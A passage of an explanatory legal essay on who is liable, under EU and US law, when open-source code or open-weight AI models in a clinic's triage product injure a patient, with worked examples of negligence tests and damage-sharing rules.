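**The clinic** used the product but did not make or sell it, so the directive's strict liability does not apply to it unless it substantially modified the software. Otherwise, national law governs the patient's claim against the clinic. In most countries the patient would have to prove that the clinic failed to take reasonable care, perhaps because no nurse reviewed the low ratings, and the directive's presumptions about defects don't apply to that question. When the AI Act's high-risk duties begin, the clinic will have to follow the product's instructions and assign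 competent people to oversee it, and a breach of these duties could help the patient show negligence.

Some countries go further. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a French boy burned by a defective heated mattress during surgery in Besançon. It held that the old directive did not cover a hospital that merely used the mattress, so France could hold the hospital liable without fault. The same reasoning probably applies to the new directive. Sweden, Finland and Denmark have patient insurance schemes that can pay without proof of negligence. Patients with identical injuries could therefore have very different claims against their clinics, depending on where they live.

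The boundary between strict liability and national fault rules is also unclear for distributors. Denmark wants to keep a rule that a distributor must prove it did not make the product dangerous. To justify this, Denmark relies on a clause in the directive that preserves national claims based on something other than a defect. The law firm Reed Smith says distributors defending claims may find it important whether the directive allows the Danish rule.

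If the patient's losses came to €300,000, the integrator would have to pay the full amount, even if the clinic was partly to blame. If a national court then found the clinic one-third responsible, the integrator might recover €100,000 from it, but the patient would not have to wait for that outcome.

The European Commission's AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped people who sue parties like the clinic. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's proven fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the gaps this left with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who wants a new approach. The Parliament is divided over bringing such rules back. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der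 Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member's response to the claim that liability would hold back innovation: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

### Can an integrator check everything it uses?

The main objection to this division is that integrators cannot inspect all the code they use. Suppose a product contains 400 open-source packages, and a proper review of each takes 20 hours at €100 an hour. The reviews would cost €800,000, and the packages would keep changing. Even then, reviewers could miss a hidden backdoor like the one in XZ.

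The Cyber Resilience Act is largely consistent with this. It calls for checks in proportion to the risk, not a review of every line of code, and the required component list only has to cover the product's direct dependencies. The EU has also funded free tools that help smaller companies identify components and deal with vulnerabilities (Loungou, 2026, *Eclipse Foundation Releases Free Toolkit to Help SMEs Prepare*).

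The liability directive is stricter, because an integrator that checked carefully still has to pay if someone gets hurt. The integrator therefore has to count the patient's losses among its own costs when it decides how much to spend on testing, insurance and better components, though it isn't required to inspect everything. It chose the library, decided to use it for medical triage and set the price of the product, which it can raise if safer components cost more. The volunteers who wrote the library charge nothing for it, so they can't pass on costs this way, and they may not know that anyone is using their code on patients.

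An integrator can also pay for work upstream instead of doing all the checking itself. In the earlier example, a hundred firms could have paid for a repair through a shared fund, but each did better by waiting for the others to pay. For security flaws, the repair duty makes waiting riskier, because a firm has to fix its own product or risk a fine if no repair arrives. Some firms will still wait, since the finished repair will be free for everyone.

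The Act makes this kind of funding easier, since volunteers don't count as manufacturers merely because manufacturers sponsor them. It also allows the Commission to set up voluntary security checks for free software. Manufacturers could pay for these checks, and one good check of a popular library could serve every company that uses it.

The argument that integrators have the money is weaker for small integrators. A start-up with €60,000 in annual sales could not pay the patient's €300,000 without insurance, and the patient might recover little if the start-up went bankrupt. Large companies may also respond by replacing volunteer projects with components from paid suppliers, which would protect their customers but would not help the projects they stopped using.

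The objection fails in the clinic's case, though, because the integrator did not need to read the library's code to discover that it cut off long notes. A tester could have found this out in an afternoon by giving the product a few long notes with the urgent symptom at the end.

The objection is strongest for flaws deep inside open-weight models. An integrator can pay a programmer to repair a library, but it can't retrain a model properly if the developer won't share the training data. It can still add filters, switch to another model or restrict what the product does. If none of those makes the product safe enough, European law gives the integrator a financial reason not to sell it for triage.

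## Negligence claims over open-source code and models in the United States

Under European law, the clinic's patient could claim against the integrator without proving that anyone was careless, but in the United States the patient would probably have to prove carelessness. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) explains that negligence is the only form of liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. No state court has clearly settled whether software is a product, which can be subject to strict liability, or a service, which falls under ordinary negligence.

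A negligence claim against the integrator or the clinic would be fairly routine, but hardly anyone has brought one against people who give software away.

### Why injured people rarely sue open-source contributors

Almost every software licence supplies the program "as is" and disclaims liability for what it does. Choi (2025) notes in *Tainted Source Code* that American courts have mostly deferred to such terms since the mid-1990s, particularly when the user lost only money. The terms are a weaker defence against someone who never accepted the licence, such as a patient harmed by software that a clinic uses.

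Courts also rarely award damages in negligence for purely financial losses. Musser (2025) observes in *Software Torts and Software Contracts* that tort law, which covers compensation for wrongs other than breach of contract, generally doesn't make developers pay for economic injuries from bad code. This rule would apply to a company that lost money when attackers hijacked its Ray cluster, but not to the patient, who was physically injured. Courts have made some exceptions for data breaches.

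Injured people have to find someone to sue. GitHub records which account made each change, but it doesn't require accounts to be traceable to real people. Nobody has identified the person behind the account that planted the backdoor in XZ Utils. Since 2022 the major platforms have begun to require a second login step, which makes an account harder to steal but doesn't reveal who owns it. If the injured person does find a contributor, that contributor may have no company, no insurance and little money, so few lawyers would take the case for a share of the damages.

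Contributors can also argue that the First Amendment protects code as speech, but this defence will probably fail if running the code injures someone. Early court decisions accepted that publishing source code counts as speech. Choi finds, however, that most courts have given software only weak protection, because people value a program mainly for what it does and not for the ideas it expresses.

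Few people have pressed for making open-source developers liable. Choi cites a 2024 review of legal scholarship that found no article endorsing the idea. Many scholars fear losing the benefits of open-source code. One study estimates that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if it didn't exist. In a 2024 Lawfare article, Meyers and Gilbert describe exempting open-source developers from liability as the majority opinion. They accept that the exemption has some merit but think it deserves more scrutiny.

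### How the law treats donors of bad food and blood

Choi begins with older kinds of gift. If charity excused carelessness, a person who gave away bad food would be safe from a lawsuit. American law once protected charitable institutions in this way. Massachusetts adopted the rule in 1876, and about 40 states had it by 1938. Most states abandoned it from the 1940s onwards, partly because liability insurance had become easier to get and partly because judges saw no reason for a victim to bear the loss when the wrongdoer was a charity.

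Legislators then worried that companies would throw food away instead of donating it. California passed a law to protect food donors in 1977, and within ten years every state had one. In 1996 Congress passed the Bill Emerson Good Samaritan Food Donation Act, which protects people who donate apparently wholesome food in good faith, except from claims over gross negligence (especially bad carelessness) or intentional misconduct. The state laws also left donors liable for some kinds of fault, but how serious the fault had to be varied by state.

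The law on donated blood developed similarly. Patients sometimes caught hepatitis or HIV from transfusions, and a few early courts treated infected blood like defective food, for which the seller was liable without fault. Most courts and nearly all state legislatures rejected this approach because hospitals needed blood and no test could then guarantee that it was safe. But they still let patients sue for negligence.

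Choi concludes from these two histories that people who donate code should not get full immunity either. Lawmakers wanted food and blood donations to continue, so they protected donors from strict liability or from claims over minor mistakes, but they never removed the duty of care entirely. Choi would therefore make contributors and maintainers liable for negligence, with a higher threshold than usual because their work is charitable.

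The comparison has weak points. A 2006 review found no documented lawsuit against a food donor, either before or after the federal law, so the food laws are evidence of what legislators thought fair but not of how courts would apply the rule. In the blood cases, patients mostly sued blood banks and hospitals, not donors. Choi answers that the work of a project's maintainers is more like a blood bank's, since they receive other people's contributions and decide what to pass on. A food bank also knows that people will eat what it hands out, whereas the volunteers in the clinic example may not have known that anyone was using their library to sort patients. That difference could decide the case, because negligence covers only foreseeable harm.

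### How careful a volunteer would have to be

Choi considers three standards, and the volunteers who left a confirmed bug unfixed for eight months could fare differently under each.

Under ordinary negligence, a jury decides what a reasonable person would have done. It could decide that eight months was too long even if most open-source projects are just as slow.

Under the professional negligence standard used for doctors, expert witnesses describe what competent practitioners normally do, and the jury has to defer to them. The volunteers would have a good defence if experts testified that small unpaid projects often take that long.

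Under a gross negligence standard, the patient would have to show an obvious and serious failure. Leaving a bug in a free text-handling library probably wouldn't qualify, but ignoring a message that the bug was endangering patients might.

The choice of standard depends partly on whether the country has too much free code or too little. The United States throws away large amounts of good food, and food donors get the lenient standard of gross negligence. Blood is scarce, and patients worry about its quality. Choi thinks software is more like blood because it has too much poor code and too few skilled maintainers. Choi therefore leans towards the professional standard, but accepts that lawmakers who want to encourage free code could reasonably prefer gross negligence.

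The professional standard can protect an industry that is slow to adopt a precaution, as the blood cases also show. By the late 1960s, scientists had developed a cheap way to remove hepatitis B from plasma, but the industry didn't commonly use it until the early 1980s. A blood bank that followed common practice would have met a strict professional standard throughout that period. Some courts responded by letting juries decide that the whole industry had been careless. Software developers disagree about good practice even more than blood banks did, as Choi acknowledges, so a defendant could probably find an expert to testify that almost any common habit is normal.

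### Duties for hosting platforms, and an exception for research

Choi calls GitHub and similar sites "code banks" and would give them duties of their own rather than make them liable for every mistake their users make. A large platform might have to verify contributors' identities, scan projects for vulnerabilities and list the components each one uses. It costs less for one platform to run these checks for millions of projects than for each project to arrange its own.

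Platforms could also warn users when a project is at risk of being abandoned. According to figures Choi cites, more than 60% of projects depend on one or two developers, and about 18% stop receiving maintenance in a given year. Choi suggests that platforms could require more than one maintainer for critical projects. In the clinic example, a notice that the library had stopped receiving updates might have alerted the integrator. A vulnerability scan would have missed the bug because it was not a security flaw.

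The main legal obstacle is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields websites from most claims over what their users post. Courts have recently narrowed it. In a 2021 case, parents argued that a Snapchat feature that displayed users' speed had encouraged reckless driving that killed their children. A federal appeals court let the claim proceed because it concerned the app's design rather than its users' posts. Choi thinks courts could treat safeguards on a code platform as design too. But courts have mostly rejected claims that other websites should have checked users' identities or ages, so suing GitHub on this basis would be very risky.

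The third part of the proposal is a safe harbour for academic code. Researchers publish code so that others can check their results, and much of it barely runs. Making researchers liable for its flaws would discourage openness without protecting many users. To qualify, a researcher would put the code on a platform reserved for research, where companies would be less likely to copy it into products by accident. The protection could end if the work became widely used. Choi gives the example of Tiny Images, an academic dataset from MIT that became an important resource for training image recognition systems.

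### Extending the duty to AI models

Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, applies the same reasoning to models and argues that liability shouldn't depend on openness. A developer that releases a model for free may do the public a lot of good, but it should still have to take reasonable care. People have tended to assume that the label "open source" brings automatic immunity, so critics of open models have focused on whether a particular model deserves the label, which Choi thinks misses the point.

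The argument that people who give their work away should face less liability is weaker for models than for hobby projects. A company that spends millions of dollars training a model and gives away the weights usually hopes to gain from it, and it can afford insurance.

The standard of reasonable care could also depend on what the developer releases. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) uses the term "open spectrum AI" because such systems are free and public only to some degree. If a developer keeps the training data secret, users have fewer ways to find and repair a flaw themselves, which is a good reason to expect clearer warnings from the developer.

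The timing of a developer's care also matters more for models than for code. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer can't monitor or correct a model after publishing the weights, so most of the care has to come before release, in testing the model and deciding whether to publish it at all. After release, the developer can still publish warnings and better versions, as the clinic's developer could have done.

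### One rule for AI, or several

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for liability over foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. Many other scholars prefer strict liability or product liability. One of Ramakrishnan's objections to product liability is that it generally depends on a commercial sale or distribution, so it would miss many open releases, harm from stolen weights, and harm from models that a company uses only internally, all of which negligence covers.

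The other objection to strict liability is that it may discourage developers from releasing models that benefit other people. Suppose a free model saves other people $10 million and causes $2 million of harm that no affordable safeguard would reduce. A strictly liable developer would pay the $2 million and receive none of the $10 million, so it might not release the model. Under negligence, a court can count the public benefit when deciding whether releasing the model was reasonable, but if it finds that it was, the victims go uncompensated.

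Ramakrishnan admits that negligence law often gives no remedy when a careless developer's model defrauds a customer or causes severe emotional distress, and would extend the duty of care to such cases. Victims may also struggle to prove what the developer did wrong. Under Ramakrishnan's proposed "behavioral malfunction doctrine", a victim who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could put the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The doctrine would be most useful when a chatbot has urged a child to commit suicide. It would help the clinic's patient less in a claim against the model's developer, because the library had cut off the note before the model received it.

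Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that no single liability rule will work well for AI. They would use negligence in some settings, and product liability, strict liability or special legislation in others. They expect it would usually be unworkable to treat all AI as a product, or all of it as a service. They also think the difficulty of looking inside a model matters less than many scholars think, because a court can judge whether a company behaved reasonably, or whether a design was defective, without knowing how the model reached its answer.

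In the clinic example, their approach might put the triage product under product liability and the clinic's use of it under negligence. That seems sensible for companies that know what they are selling or buying. It is harder on developers of open-weight models, who can't know whether strangers will use a model to write poems or rank patients. If liability varied with the use, these developers would have to prepare for the strictest rule or try to restrict uses in their licences.

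The two positions overlap. Ramakrishnan accepts that extending product liability to AI models may be justified on balance, and Abraham and Sharkey would keep negligence for some cases. On free releases, Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument, because a rule for commercial products may not cover them.

### The AI LEAD Act and other new rules

Congress could change these rules. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let people sue AI developers under a new federal claim based on product liability. It was still a proposal in late July 2026, according to Ramakrishnan's article. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Another proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would require AI developers to "prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users", and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce that duty.

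A California law, AB 316, in force since January 2026, already bars defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. It applies to those who developed, modified or used the system, so neither the integrator nor the clinic could use that defence. The patient would still have to prove the rest of the case. Another California law, SB 243, lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, which are designed to act as friends or partners.

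Courts have said little so far. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a family sued over the suicide of a teenager who had been talking to a chatbot. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case and was willing to treat the chatbot app as a product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, along with four related cases, so no jury decided whether the company had been careless. The case also concerned a commercial service, so it is a poor guide to how a court would treat free code or weights.

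### Which precautions were worth taking

American judges and scholars often explain reasonable care by weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard, Judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is careless if it skips a precaution when B < P × L, where B is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would reduce the probability of harm without eliminating it, the fair comparison is between its cost and the resulting reduction in expected harm.

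Suppose the library's bug created a 1% chance that one of the clinic's patients would suffer an injury worth $1,000,000 over the eight months. The expected harm was $10,000. The table uses invented figures to compare six precautions, each taken alone.

| Precaution | Cost | Chance of injury afterwards | Expected harm prevented | Cost plus remaining expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator tests long notes and corrects its product | $1,000 | 0.1% | $9,000 | $2,000 |
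| Clinic has a nurse check 5% of low ratings | $1,250 | 0.5% | $5,000 | $6,250 |
| Volunteers patch the library | $3,000 | 0.4% | $6,000 | $7,000 |
| Developer posts a warning | $200 | 0.7% | $3,000 | $7,200 |
| Clinic has a nurse check every low rating | $25,000 | 0.1% | $9,000 | $26,000 |
| Developer retrains the model to detect incomplete notes | $2,000,000 | 0.3% | $7,000 | $2,003,000 |

Each of the first four precautions costs less than the harm it would prevent, so a jury using Hand's test could find all four parties careless. The last two cost more than they would save, so leaving them undone was reasonable. The figures for the volunteers assume that their time is worth as much as a paid engineer's and that they could have foreseen an injury to a patient.

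Hand's test can therefore make several parties liable for the same accident. The cheapest-cost-avoider test selects only one of them, which Varian calls the least-cost avoider. The final column helps to identify that party because it adds the cost of each precaution to the expected harm that would remain. A warning from the developer is the cheapest precaution, but many people would miss it. The integrator's test has the lowest total, at $2,000. After that test, only $1,000 of expected harm remains, so the clinic would waste money by spending $1,250 on a nurse to look for the same flaw.

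The answer can change when many products use the same library. Suppose 50 integrators each supply one clinic like this one. If every integrator runs its own test, the total is 50 × $2,000, or $100,000. Now suppose the volunteers patch the library for $3,000 instead, and ignore the cost of installing the patch. If all 50 integrators install it promptly and the chance of injury at each clinic falls to 0.1%, the total is $53,000, and the volunteers are the cheapest cost avoiders. If the integrators are slow and the chance falls only to 0.4%, the total is $203,000, and separate tests are better.

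Choi uses a similar argument against proposals to make only the final seller liable. The US Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a group set up by Congress, recommended holding "final goods assemblers" responsible for attacks on flaws they knew about and hadn't patched. Choi replies that maintainers often know best how their code works and how it fails. An average Java program contains 148 outside components, which together change about 1,500 times a year, so no assembler can study them all closely. American product liability law already takes a middle position for physical goods. A component's maker can be liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker played a substantial part in fitting it into the final product.

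But many integrators skip even the easy checks. *Tragedy of the Digital Commons* (Sharma, 2023) finds that companies that build proprietary software add to the burden on open-source maintainers by failing to take basic precautions. The clinic's integrator, for example, never tested its product on long notes.

Liability also has little effect on people who can't pay. Even if a patch is the cheapest solution, a volunteer with no savings has no more time to write it when threatened with a $1,000,000 judgment. An integrator facing the same threat can pay the volunteer to write the patch.

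### Dividing $1,000,000

Suppose a jury sets the patient's damages at $1,000,000 and assigns 50% of the fault to the integrator, 20% to the developer, 20% to the clinic and 10% to the volunteers, who have no money. It assigns none to the hosting platform, which nobody had told about the bug.

In some states, liability is several, meaning each defendant pays only its own share. The patient would receive $500,000 from the integrator, $200,000 from the developer and $200,000 from the clinic. The volunteers' $100,000 share would go unpaid, leaving the patient with $900,000.

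Under joint liability, the patient can collect the whole $1,000,000 from any defendant able to pay it. If the integrator paid everything, it could recover $200,000 each from the developer and the clinic, but it would have to cover the volunteers' share. Some states divide an unpaid share among the remaining defendants in proportion to their fault, which here is 5 to 2 to 2 for the integrator, developer and clinic.

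| | Several liability | Joint liability | Joint liability, unpaid share spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator pays | $500,000 | $600,000 | $555,556 |
| Developer pays | $200,000 | $200,000 | $222,222 |
| Clinic pays | $200,000 | $200,000 | $222,222 |
| Volunteers pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Patient receives | $900,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The difference is much larger if the integrator has gone bankrupt. The patient would then receive only $400,000 under several liability, but still $1,000,000 under joint liability. Under the joint rule, the developer and the clinic might have to pay $500,000 each, although the jury found each only 20% at fault. Joint liability therefore gives developers and clinics a reason to avoid uninsured partners. It could also make a wealthy developer reluctant to publish weights that a small start-up might use carelessly.

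Some states mix the two rules. In negligence cases, California generally makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but only severally liable for pain and suffering. If $600,000 of the patient's damages were economic and $400,000 were for pain and suffering, the patient would recover the full $600,000 and 90% of the $400,000, or $960,000 in total.

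The volunteers pay nothing in any of these versions, so suing them would not have brought the patient any extra money. Under several liability, suing them could cost the patient $100,000, because blaming the volunteers reduces what the other defendants owe. The integrator would have more reason than the patient to tell the jury that the volunteers were at fault.

### Would volunteers stop contributing?

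A volunteer who earns nothing from a project can avoid liability by leaving it, and one departure can do a lot of damage. In 2016 a programmer withdrew 17 lines of JavaScript from a public collection and "broke the internet", according to a headline Choi cites. Even a small chance of being sued could drive volunteers away, because they would have to pay a lawyer to defend against a weak claim. A similar fear seems to have discouraged food donations. Walmart had reportedly held back from donating over worries about liability, although nobody could point to a lawsuit against a food donor.

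Choi replies that some discouragement would be useful, because it would reduce careless contributions and encourage dedicated maintainers to work more professionally. Choi also notes that when platforms began to require the second login step, several prominent maintainers threatened to abandon their projects. The platforms went ahead, and GitHub reported that nearly 95% of the code contributors it asked in 2023 had complied. This is weak evidence about liability, because a lawsuit that could cost maintainers their homes is a much stronger reason to quit than a login step that takes a few seconds.

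A lenient standard would answer more of the objection. If volunteers were liable only for gross negligence, and could meet their duty by posting a clear warning or marking a project as unmaintained, complying would take them minutes instead of weekends. The rule would have to avoid punishing maintainers who respond to bug reports, because some would stop confirming bugs if doing so created a duty to fix them.

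AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns that the reforms now under discussion would also discourage developers from releasing the most capable open models. It lists California, New York, Rhode Island, Massachusetts and Vermont among the places that have sought to write into law, or expand, developers' liability for what others do with their models. R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* recommends liability shields that vary with the level of risk. Such a shield could protect a small text classifier but not a model that helps people make weapons, though someone would have to decide how risky each model is.

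### Would platforms remove too much?

A hosting platform earns little from any one free project. Suppose it makes $5 a year from a library worth $10,000 a year to its users, and its lawyers put the expected liability from hosting it at $50 a year. Deleting the library would save the platform $45 a year but cost users $10,000 a year. Legal scholars call the equivalent problem for speech collateral censorship, in which a website removes lawful material to protect itself from liability.

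Choi limits this risk by asking platforms for safeguards and factual labels rather than editorial judgements. A negligence rule would also not require a platform to be right every time. A court dismissed trademark claims against eBay over counterfeit jewellery partly because the company had made reasonable efforts to find and remove fakes. A platform that promptly passed on reports and labelled neglected projects could make a similar defence without deleting the projects. Labelling the clinic's library would have been better than removing it, since deleting the page would not have repaired the copy inside the triage product.

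Identity checks are harder to defend. Some contributors use false names because they fear harassment or their own governments, and a determined attacker may be able to buy a stolen identity. Choi points out that people who refuse the checks could still publish on their own websites or smaller platforms. Fewer people would find their code there, including people who might notice its flaws.

### Would companies stop looking for flaws?

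Liability may discourage companies from testing, because their own test records, like flaw reports from outsiders, can become evidence against them. Ramakrishnan considers this one of the most serious defects of using liability to govern AI, because society depends heavily on the leading developers to discover what their own models might do.

A company can be negligent even if it didn't know about a danger, as long as a reasonable company would have discovered it. The integrator couldn't excuse itself by saying it had never tried a long note. But the patient can argue that the integrator should have tried one only because that test was obvious and easy to run. For an unfamiliar danger in a new kind of model, nobody outside the company may know which test it should have run.

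The lenient standard that protects volunteers could make this problem worse. Gross negligence is easiest to prove against someone who knew of a danger and ignored it, so a maintainer who never reads bug reports might be safer from liability than one who reads them and falls behind. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would ease the problem by letting a model's behaviour alone get a case to a jury. A developer would then gain less from having no test records, and records of careful testing would help its defence.

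Ramakrishnan doesn't expect changes to liability law to fully solve the problem, and calls for regulation under which the government or neutral experts make sure that developers investigate their models' risks. Developers could then no longer avoid learning about a danger by choosing not to look.
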